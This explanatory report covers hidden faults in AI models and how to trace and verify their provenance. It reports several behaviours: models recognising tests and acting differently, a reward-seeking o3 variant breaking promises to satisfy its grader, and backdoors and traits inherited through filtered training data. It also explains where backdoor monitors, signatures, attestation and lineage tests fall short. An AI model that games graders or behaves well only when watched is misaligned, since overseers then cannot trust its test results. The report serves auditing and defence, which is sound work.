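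A fault can also get into a model through its training data without anyone planting it. Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that backdoors can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

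Anyone who asks the student about animals may see its preference for cats, so the failure is not statistically rare. But a tester who has read the training data has seen only numbers and has no reason to ask about animals. If the student had instead inherited a bias toward one seller, the shop's 500 refund requests would reveal it only by luck.

Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed from teacher to student only when the two models shared a base model. Their explanation is that training adjusts the student's weights to bring its output closer to the teacher's. If both models started from the same weights, an adjustment towards the teacher's numbers also moves the student partly towards the teacher's other traits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that the student can recover a bias from the numbers only if it has the same internal links as the teacher between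 that bias and its traces in the numbers.

Auditors cannot rule out subliminal learning just because the teacher and student models have different origins. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, paired small models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, and found some transfer in every combination. When students trained on number lists, transfer was usually much weaker between different models than when teacher and student were the same model. Among the students that named the animal more readily than every control student, the median rise in probability was 35 percentage points for same-model pairs and 0.8 points for pairs that differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data. But when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, a common way to make small models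 from large ones, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues found transfer with full training, though in a much smaller model.

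Nief and colleagues also found that one student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, and in 13 percent when the test left them out. The baseline was 9 percent. This matters whoever turns out to be right, because a tester whose instructions differ from the finished product's could easily miss a trait that its users will meet.

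Filtering the content of such data does not remove the trait, so it is useful to know which model wrote the data. Tracing it back one generation may not be enough. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes chains of models in which each model learned from the one before. When a trait reached the first student, it faded slowly and was still present further down the chain.

Examining a model's internals can also help here. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports identifying inherited traits from the changes in the student's weights, without access to the training data. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a single pattern in the teacher's activations carried the trait. When the researchers suppressed that pattern while the teacher generated the data, nearly all of the effect disappeared. However, a developer looking for an unknown fault would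 lack the researchers' advantage of knowing which trait they had given the teacher.

### Systems that recognise a test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect whether the car was in a laboratory test. The software ran the emission controls in full during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the fault, because the result would have been clean every time. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the higher emissions by loading measuring equipment into cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

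Volkswagen designed its software to tell tests from real use, but a language model can develop this ability without anyone intending it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the ability in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked in several ways which kind each one was. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest, and all three families now have newer models.

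Li and colleagues asked the models outright, so they measured whether a model can recognise a test, not whether it does so unprompted or acts differently as a result. They cite several studies suggesting that recognising a test can affect behaviour. When researchers altered the internal signals associated with this recognition, the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, which included a chance to commit blackmail, because the model had often written that it seemed to be in a test. The company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

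Training may push models toward such faults. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scores well. A model that does what its developers want will behave the same as one that does what it thinks the grader rewards, as long as the two goals call for the same behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell these models apart. They trained two copies of one model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise.

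With a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the other copy. With a version from earlier in the same training run, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The run did not include safety training, so these figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But the widening gap suggests that the training made the model more sensitive to its beliefs about its grader. A model like this can score well on an honesty test because it expects the test to reward honesty, and the score is then a poor guide to what it will do when it expects something else to be rewarded.

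The natural response is to make tests more realistic, as it was for diesel cars. OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the model under test write a new one. The earlier answers still come from another model, though, and when Li and colleagues examined the method, they found that model's style still affected the ratings even after they had replaced the last nine messages.

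Agents are harder to test. To learn whether an agent would delete a customer's live database, a tester needs a database that the agent takes to be live, and customers can't be expected to lend real ones. Li and colleagues propose a more modest step, publishing with every safety result a measure of how easily models recognise the test. Readers would then know how much to discount a weak test, though the measure would not fix the test itself.

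### Watching the system in service

After release, a monitor can check real inputs, so testers don't have to imitate them. An attacker must send the trigger to use a backdoor, which gives the monitor a chance to detect it. Petrowitsch and colleagues and Khilar both describe *Watch the Weights*, a method that flags an input if it strongly activates the directions that fine-tuning changed most. It caught between 56 and 100 percent of triggered prompts, depending on the model, and falsely flagged at most about 1 percent of ordinary ones.

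In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), all the detectors had an AUROC above 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well, but several did worse when the trigger depended on context.

Even a 1 percent false alarm rate is a burden on a busy system. If the refund agent handles 10,000 requests a day, the monitor will stop about 100 legitimate ones daily, while a real attack might come once a year or never. The shop can manage this if a clerk handles the stopped requests. This works less well for an agent that users expect to run unattended overnight.

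A trigger monitor would not detect a model that behaves worse because it has concluded that nobody is checking. Detecting this requires comparing what the system does in service with what it did in tests, using the same definition of failure for both. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a kind of grader, and a model that has learned to satisfy graders may behave well wherever it expects one. The comparison is therefore most informative when it includes work that the model had no reason to think anyone would review.

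## Provenance records for data and models

A buyer who cannot test an AI system for a hidden fault can at least find out where the system came from. Aircraft and electronics companies trace critical parts this way, and they reject a part without records of its origin even if it passes inspection.

Parts need papers because an inspector can run only tests that don't damage them. Measuring a bolt shows its size, but finding out how much load it can bear means breaking it. Manufacturers therefore break a few bolts from each production lot and apply the result to the rest. Without papers, nobody can tell which lot's results apply to a bolt. Papers also show what has happened to a part since it left the factory. Airlines have to retire a turbine disc after a set number of flights, and a disc near its limit can look just like a new one. Some dealers have sold chips from scrapped circuit boards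 as new, and these chips may pass an electrical test and then fail months later.

After a failure, provenance records show where else to look for the same fault. If an investigator traces a broken bolt to a bad batch of steel, the lot number identifies the other aircraft with bolts from that batch. *ALOHA* (D’Avino, Nocera and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car maker that knows every component of each model and can therefore recall all the cars with a defective one.

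Recalls matter at least as much for AI, because every copy of a model has the same faults and developers build new models from old ones. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) recount in *AIBoMGen* that Stanford researchers found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, an open image dataset. A developer could tell at once which of its models to examine if its records listed LAION-5B, but not if they listed only "public images".

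### From model cards to bills of materials

In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, the oldest of the AI records, named after the datasheets that come with electronic components. In a datasheet, the people who built a dataset explain why they collected it, what it contains, how they gathered and cleaned it, and which uses suit it. Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed at about the same time, similarly describe a trained model's intended uses, the conditions of its tests and its known limitations.

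Both are voluntary, and their authors decide how much to write. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, a model card is a text file with a block of labelled data at the top and prose underneath. The site offers a template for the prose, but few authors follow it. D’Avino and colleagues looked at the 10,000 most downloaded models and found the template's heading "Training Data" in 1,118 cards and "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" in 572.

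Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to write and publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the EU's AI Office. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. California has required developers to write a "high-level summary" of their training data since January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin's alert *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), this summary must cover 12 categories of information, including the sources or owners of the data and whether it contains copyrighted, personal or synthetic material.

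An AI bill of materials is the most strictly structured provenance record, because it consists of named fields that a program can read and check. The two main formats for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI. A CycloneDX file opens with the name of the format, its version and a serial number. It then describes the model as a component, with a name, a licence and a link, and has fields for the task, architecture, datasets and test results. Each dataset can have its own entry, with an owner and a licence.

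Ideally, the software that trains a model would fill in these fields, but often a program copies them from the model card afterwards. ALOHA, D'Avino and colleagues' tool, does this. In their sample file for a 3-billion-parameter language model, the list of datasets is empty because the model's author had not named any. A stricter format makes such omissions easier to see but does not supply the missing information.

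Some proposals add fields that a program can compute. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a record that includes a hash of the model file, which is a short string that a program calculates from the file. Changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the hash. The shop with the refund agent could compare the hash of the model it tested with the hash of the one now on its server to check whether the model had changed. The record also covers the software around the model and settings such as the precision of its numbers.

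### Tracing one chatbot

Suppose a boiler manufacturer's chatbot tells a heating engineer to set a valve to 4 bar when the correct setting is 3 bar. The company's bill of materials for the chatbot lists four possible sources of the mistake.

| Component | What the record holds | Who filled it in |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval documents, which the system searches for passages to add to each prompt | 640 manuals, with the version, date and hash of each | The company's documentation team |
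| Quantised copy, a compressed version of the tuned model that runs on the server | Number of bits per weight, compression tool, hash, link to the full-size model | The engineer who compressed it |
| Tuning data | 18,000 old support answers, and 6,000 answers from a named commercial model | The team that tuned the model |
| Base model | Name, version, licence and hash; training data "from public, licensed and synthetic sources" | The outside developer |

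The chatbot's log shows which manual it retrieved for the question. That manual gives 3 bar, so the chatbot's answer of 4 bar did not come from the documents. The chatbot runs a quantised model, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, and this can change some answers. An engineer therefore puts the question to the full-size model several times. It also answers 4 bar each time, so compression is an unlikely cause. The engineer then searches the tuning data and finds 4 bar in 212 support answers from before the company changed the valve.

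The company removes those answers and tunes the model again. Its records show that two other chatbots learned from the same support answers, so it can correct those chatbots before anyone complains. The staff also notice that they ran their functional test on the full-size model, although customers use the compressed one.

If the support answers had been correct, the search would have ended at the base model. The developer's description of the training data is too general to search, so the company could only have asked the developer for help or switched to another model. The entry for the 6,000 machine-written answers is useful because a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems harmless.

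### How complete the records are

Few public models come with a record as full as the boiler company's. The largest measurement so far is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* by Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026). From 2.9 million public models, they kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each one, they ran a program that builds a CycloneDX file from the model's public page and scores its completeness out of 100.

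The average score was 54.3, and 269 models shared the top score of 68.7. The average overstates how good the records are, because every file got all 20 points in a category that covers fields such as the format name and serial number. Files averaged less than 20 percent of the 30 points for model-card information.

The individual fields are more informative than the score. A licence appeared in 73 percent of files, datasets in 39 percent, technical limitations in 17 percent and a safety assessment in 10 percent. Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. If a company applied the aircraft rule and accepted only models whose pages named a licence, a dataset and a research paper, it would have 6,373 models left, or 6.5 percent.

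The program itself caused some of the gaps, which Erfan and colleagues acknowledge could happen. It found no statement of intended use in any file, even though D'Avino and colleagues had found hundreds of model cards with a heading such as "Intended uses & limitations".

The smaller ALOHA evaluation helps separate missing information from information that a program failed to find. The researchers drew a random sample of 312 from the 1,643 models with at least 100 downloads and 100 likes. ALOHA filled in 61 percent of the fields the researchers expected. It found a licence for 91 percent of the models, datasets for 28 percent and test results for 13 percent.

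The researchers then read the model cards to find out why the other 1,470 fields were empty. The information was missing from the card in 78 percent of cases and in an unexpected place in 22 percent. In the few remaining cases, the author had restricted access to the card. A program that found every misplaced item would raise the share of filled fields from 61 to about 69 percent. Better software would therefore help, but card authors would have to supply most of the missing information.

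These studies mostly cover what volunteers and companies post on one website. For the big developers, the best evidence is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before. That fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and kept only nine unchanged. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

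Training data was among the weakest areas. The 13 companies met 31 percent of the indicators on how they acquired their data and 15 percent of those on its properties, such as its size and mix of languages. IBM met all the indicators on properties, while eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, met none. Releasing a model's weights did not guarantee openness about data, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all scored below the average overall.

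No company, not even IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions can score high on a functional test by reproducing memorized answers, so a reader who doesn't know the overlap cannot tell how much to trust the score.

The EU's rules have since led developers to publish more documents. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) could find no training-data summaries from the leading developers. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tracker by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, now lists 80, including several from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The power to enforce the requirement probably contributed to the increase.

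AIAL has graded 64 of these for transparency and usefulness. All 14 graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic got a D+ for usefulness. The only A+ grades for usefulness went to Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI, all far smaller operations. The lab also found no summary for 46 models that seem to need one. These models include four of IBM's Granite models and Writer's Palmyra X5, although IBM and Writer were among the three most open companies in the transparency index. Some of the missing summaries may exist but be hard to find, because developers don't publish them in a consistent place or format.

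### The dispute over disclosure

Developers could fill many of these gaps, but some have gone to court to avoid it. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block California's law. It invoked the Fifth Amendment to protect its trade secrets and the First Amendment to argue that the state cannot make it speak (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*).

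The trade-secret argument has some force, because developers spend a great deal on choosing, cleaning and mixing data, and a rival who knew the full method could skip much of that work. It is weaker against a general summary, which gives a rival little to copy. OpenAI's California disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labelled data and user data. Orr points out that a copyright holder cannot tell from this list whether OpenAI used a particular work.

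Wan and colleagues and Orr both think that copyright lawsuits also discourage developers from disclosing their data sources. Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion, and a developer that lists its sources gives potential plaintiffs evidence. Withholding the list is sensible legal advice for a developer, but the people with a claim are among those the disclosure laws are meant to inform.

Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google have also defended some of their secrecy on security grounds. For training data, the most plausible concern is that attackers could use a detailed list of sources to choose which websites to tamper with before the developer next collects them. That is a reason to withhold the list from the public, but hardly from an auditor.

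Developers sometimes lack provenance information themselves. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013* (2025) warns that scraped data may have no clear origin, and that a company building on someone else's model may have no practical way to check what went into it. An aircraft buyer would treat gaps like these in a part's records as a reason to reject it.

Blankvoort and colleagues reply that small teams have published good summaries, so well-funded laboratories can too. Their reply addresses the cost of the paperwork but not trade secrets or lawsuits, since a small team that trains on openly licensed text has little reason to worry about either. IBM is a better counterexample because it sells its models to businesses and still met every indicator on training data.

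Much of the conflict would ease if developers showed the details only to auditors or regulators. The EU already combines a public summary with this kind of access. Its AI Office can demand documents from developers and run its own evaluations, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. The Commission has begun using its powers, asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

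Confidential access to provenance records could provide most of the benefits of publication for judging reliability. When a dataset turns out to have a problem, the urgent question is which models were trained on it. An auditor with access to the records could answer that without disclosing the models' other training data, and could also check confidentially for overlap with a benchmark. This arrangement works less well for people who don't know what to ask, such as a photographer who doesn't know that a developer collected her pictures. It also requires auditors with the time and skill to examine the records, and the public has to trust their reports.

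People who can inspect a dataset still can't see the decisions that shaped it. Orr notes that outsiders don't know how the large developers' web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, choose which pages to fetch. Research on crawlers suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites from institutions. If the refund agent has trouble with complaints in another language, the cause may be a crawler setting that isn't recorded in any summary. Martino Lena makes a similar point about safety testing, where developers decide for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She wants a public taxonomy that makes such choices visible but leaves them to developers.

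### Why a complete record is not enough

Engineers can tell a lot about how an aircraft part will behave from its paperwork, because they know how a given alloy performs after a given heat treatment and can use the lot number to find test results for similar parts. Nobody has comparable knowledge of AI models. An expert who read the full list of a model's datasets and training settings could make some good guesses, such as that it will be weak in a language that hardly appears in the data. But the expert could not calculate the model's probability of failure on demand or predict which unusual request will make it delete a database.

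A record can also be complete and correct but not detailed enough to show a fault. A developer may list every website it collected, with dates and licences, but the list would not show that 250 documents from one of them were poisoned.

Completeness scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing between models. Erfan and colleagues warn against reading their scores as a measure of quality or safety. If buyers began to demand high scores, developers could most easily respond by putting some text in every field, as already seems to have happened in thousands of descriptions. A secretive developer may still have made a very reliable model, but the buyer has to rely more on tests and will have a harder time finding the cause when something goes wrong.

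When the boiler company's chatbot gave the wrong pressure, the company's provenance record was accurate. It listed the old support answers and their dates, but nobody had yet had a reason to read them.

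## Checking that a provenance record is true

The boiler company could trust its record because its own staff had written most of it. Most buyers depend on a record written by a supplier, and suppliers make mistakes and sometimes lie. A startup can pass off a lightly modified copy of another company's model as its own. An online service can charge for an expensive model and answer with a cheap one. How a buyer can check the record depends on whether they have access to the model's files, the training run or only the model's answers.

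### Signing the files

To sign a model, a publisher computes a hash of every file in the release, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have. To check the release, a user recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing project follows this procedure, and NVIDIA signs the models in its online catalogue in much the same way.

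If both checks pass, the user has exactly the files the key's holder signed. In one respect this is better than an aircraft part's paperwork, because a hash matches only one file, whereas a dealer can pack genuine papers with a counterfeit bolt. The checks are unreliable if someone has stolen the key or the user trusts the wrong public key. They also don't show how the developer made the model.

A more common problem is that people run a different file from the one the developer signed. Many who use a model on their own computers download a quantised copy, usually from a third party, and the original developer's signature does not cover it. The third party could sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest party could add a backdoor and still produce a valid signature. To show that the copy came from the signed original, someone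 has to repeat the quantisation and get the same file, bit for bit. Such checks have proved possible for ordinary software. In continuous tests, over 96 percent of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system came out identical when rebuilt.

Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for models in GGUF, a file format for running models locally. Two contained no model weights. For 148 of the other 198, the original weights and any calibration data seemed to be available. But none of the 198 recorded all the conditions needed to repeat the quantisation, such as the compiler, processor type and rounding settings, so by the researchers' standard an outsider couldn't verify any of them.

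That zero is partly due to the standard, since GGUF has no field for these conditions and an outsider could try to guess them. Liu and Tsai tried this with eight files from four repositories of Qwen models. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they reproduced one file. After they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven on an x86 processor, the usual kind in servers, and five on an ARM processor. The eighth file came from an older version of the software, and none of the six set-ups they tried reproduced it.

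The first missing setting was the precision of each part of the model. A file labelled "4-bit" often stores some parts with more bits, and the label does not show which. The second was how the compiler rounds. A processor can calculate a × b + c with one rounding or two, and the tiny difference can change how the program scales a block of weights. Turning off the single-rounding option made the results identical on both test machines in the main comparison. The measured loss in model quality was 0.06 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

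Some quantisers also use calibration statistics, collected by running the model on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics from the same text, they got slightly different numbers, and 141 of the model's 335 blocks of data changed. A publisher therefore has to supply the original statistics, not just the sample text.

Accepting small differences as rounding errors leaves room for an attacker. With a tolerance wide enough for the machines in the study, about 2 million small random changes could go undetected among 1.1 billion weights. A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. By slightly altering the row of numbers that represents "hot", the researchers got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks detected the change.

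Recomputing a random sample of the file is also a weak check. If an attacker has changed ten blocks, a verifier must recompute about a quarter of all the blocks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one changed block.

### Attesting the training run

A signature on finished files doesn't show whether the developer trained the model as claimed. An attestation can cover this, but someone or something other than the developer has to produce it, because the developer's own account is weak evidence.

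In AIBoMGen, a prototype by Vandendriessche and colleagues, the training platform produces the provenance record, rather than the developer. Developers upload data, a starting model and settings, but cannot run their own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs a record that links them. A verifier checks the signature and recomputes the hashes.

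Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes. Larger datasets would take longer to hash, but the main drawback is that the platform accepts only a few approved types of training. These are all for classification and regression, and none would produce a chatbot. The reliability of every record also depends on the platform's one signing key, since anyone who stole it could forge a record for any model.

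*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) relies on processors that can run a program in a protected area, which the computer's owner cannot read or alter, and sign a statement of which software is running there. It uses them at each stage, from preparing the data to deployment. Each signed record includes the hash of the record before it, so nobody can later remove or replace a stage without breaking the chain of hashes. The records go into a log that allows additions but no deletions.

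In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8 percent to the time needed to fine-tune small models. It is less ready for large models, which developers train on graphics processors (GPUs). Spoczynski and colleagues say that attestation for GPUs is still incomplete. They also do not address physical attacks or side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that Intel's protected hardware has a history of side-channel weaknesses. Physical attacks are a particular worry because a developer with a motive to cheat may own the machine.

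Proof-of-training methods need no trusted platform or special chip. In the simplest version, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for each and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Repeating 1 percent of the intervals takes about 1 percent of the original computation, plus storage for all the saved weights.

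The verifier will probably catch a developer who faked the whole run, but may miss one who slipped in poisoned data during a single interval. Because of rounding, two machines rarely produce identical weights, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, which a forger could exploit. Cryptographic versions replace the repeated training with a mathematical proof that anyone can check without seeing the data. Computing the proof takes far longer than the training it covers, so the method has been limited to small models.

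### Testing a model's ancestry

Most existing models have no attestation, so a checker has to look for traces of their origin in the models themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that models with downloadable weights often pass through many developers in several countries, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a fault. If someone finds a backdoor in a base model, a lineage test can help identify the models derived from it, even when their records don't mention it.

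*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test a model's provenance using only its answers. The test relies on the observation that a fine-tuned model is usually more like its parent than like unrelated models.

1. The tester sends the same T random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and several control models that are not ancestors of the suspect.
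2. For each prompt, the tester records only the first token of each answer. Let μ be the share of prompts on which the suspect and the possible parent agree, and μᵢ the share on which the suspect and control model i agree.
3. For each control, the null hypothesis is μ ≤ μᵢ, meaning that the suspect is no closer to the possible parent than to that control. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.
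4. The tester declares descent only after rejecting every null hypothesis. With m controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. This correction keeps the overall risk of a chance result at 5 percent.

Suppose the supplier of the shop's refund agent says it trained its model from scratch. On 1,000 prompts, the model agrees with a well-known open model 400 times and with the closest of ten controls 340 times. The p-value for that control is about 0.003, and those for the others are smaller, so the tester rejects all ten null hypotheses. If the closest control had agreed 380 times, the p-value would be 0.18 and the test would be inconclusive. With 10,000 prompts and the same 40% and 38% agreement, the p-value would fall to about 0.002, although the models would be no more alike.

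In the experiments, which covered more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using more prompts found more real descendants but made the reported matches less accurate. In the harder of two collections, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall, the share of true descendants found, from 56 to 77 percent, but lowered precision, the share of reported matches that were correct, from 95 to 92 percent. Precision fell because the 5 percent limit covers only errors due to chance, and a larger sample also detects real similarities that have other causes, such as two medical models being trained on the same textbooks.

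With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95 percent and recall 80 to 90 percent. These figures depend on good controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision was 55 percent in the collection of general-purpose models and below 10 percent in the more varied one. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to defeat the test.

A tester with both models' weights can do much better. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and reordering them along with their connections doesn't change the model's output. Random starting weights favour no particular order, so if the two models are independent, a shuffled copy of the first should be about as similar to the second as the original is. If the second descends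 from the first, its units are still in the inherited order, and the shuffled copy will be less similar to it than the original is.

The tester makes T shuffled copies and counts how many are at least as similar to the second model as the original is. The p-value is

p = (1 + that count) / (T + 1).

With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model and checks whether the pairs keep the original order, which can give far smaller p-values. The false alarm rate equals the threshold the tester chooses, whatever data the developers used. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the pair correctly passed as independent.

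The tests identified all 69 related pairs among 21 public models with the same design. One of these models had trained on another 750 billion tokens after splitting from its parent, more than a third of the amount the parent had trained on. Comparing outputs was less reliable, since a programming model descended from Llama 2 differed more from Llama 2 in its answers than two unrelated models did from each other.

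A thief can defeat the exact test by shuffling a stolen model's units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that uses two sets of weights, which a thief must shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. It matches the two models' units once with each set and checks whether the matchings agree. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results were spread about as evenly as true p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs and were close to zero on all the related pairs. It also works on models of different sizes, and it showed which layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model Meta had reused in a 3-billion-parameter one.

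Other weight-based measures are less robust. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), one older fingerprint lost almost all similarity after pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller.

A weight test also counts a student model that started from its own random weights as independent of its teacher, even if it learned everything from the teacher's answers. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), quantised copies of a model had a lineage score of at least 0.996, and fine-tuned or pruned copies at least 0.855, while a model that learned from another model's outputs scored about 0.002. A low score therefore does not rule out faults or other traits inherited through training data.

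### Watermarks

A developer can prepare for disputes by putting a watermark in the model before release. One common kind is a harmless backdoor. The developer trains the model to give set answers to a few secret prompts, then sends those prompts to a suspect model. Suppose there are 20 prompts, and an unrelated model would give each set answer by chance one time in a thousand. The chance of five or more matches is then about 1 in 65 billion, so the evidence is strong even if further training has erased three quarters of the watermark.

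How much of a watermark survives depends on the training, as it does for malicious backdoors. Nikolić and colleagues say that ordinary customisation can generally weaken or remove watermarks, and that adding them may make a model worse. A thief who discovers the secret prompts can also train the model to answer them normally. A missing watermark is therefore only weak evidence that a model was developed independently, and watermarks don't help with the many models that developers released without one.

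### Checking which model answers

A customer of an online service doesn't usually see a model's weights or files. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers. They bought access to eight models from each of three services and sent the same set of questions to all 24. A program called LLMmap compared the answers with those of known models and identified the closest match.

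In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. When the researchers tested LLMmap on six set-ups of their own, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3 percent of the time and missed substitutions 5 percent of the time. At a 3 percent error rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so most of the 11 are probably real discrepancies.

The identities of the substitute models are less certain. The "GPT-5" offered by two services most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. A model that small should have done much worse. LLMmap can only match a model to those in its reference set, and in both cases even the closest match was poor.

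In the opposite case, all three services' Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the official model, but accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84 percent to about 37 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect the services cut the model's reasoning time to save money. A buyer should therefore run the functional test through the same service the finished product will use.

Partial substitution is harder to catch, because a provider that diverts one request in ten leaves most answers genuine. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for models with public weights. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer is. For an answer of L tokens, the score is

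z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where both sums run over the L tokens. Here sₜ is the surprise of token t (minus the logarithm of the probability that the local model gave it), Hₜ is the surprise the model would expect at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. Answers from the advertised model should mostly score near zero, and a score above 3 is unusual.

Honest providers complicate this because they use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A change of settings shifts all the scores together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The auditor therefore finds the temperature that centres the scores on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor runs the local model under 16 to 19 plausible settings and allows for the worst of them.

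The table gives the chance of detecting a provider that advertises Qwen3.8-27B and sends 10 percent of requests to another model.

| Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous version, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Related model that uses only part of its weights at a time | 73% | 100% |
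| Smaller model in the same family | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

For a second advertised model, Google's Gemma 4, the chance of detection was at least 89 percent with every substitute. Two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same range of settings an honest provider might use, detected none of the main substitutions in the short-answer trials. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU. But the 0 percent in the table is a serious gap, because a previous version is an obvious substitute for a provider to use.

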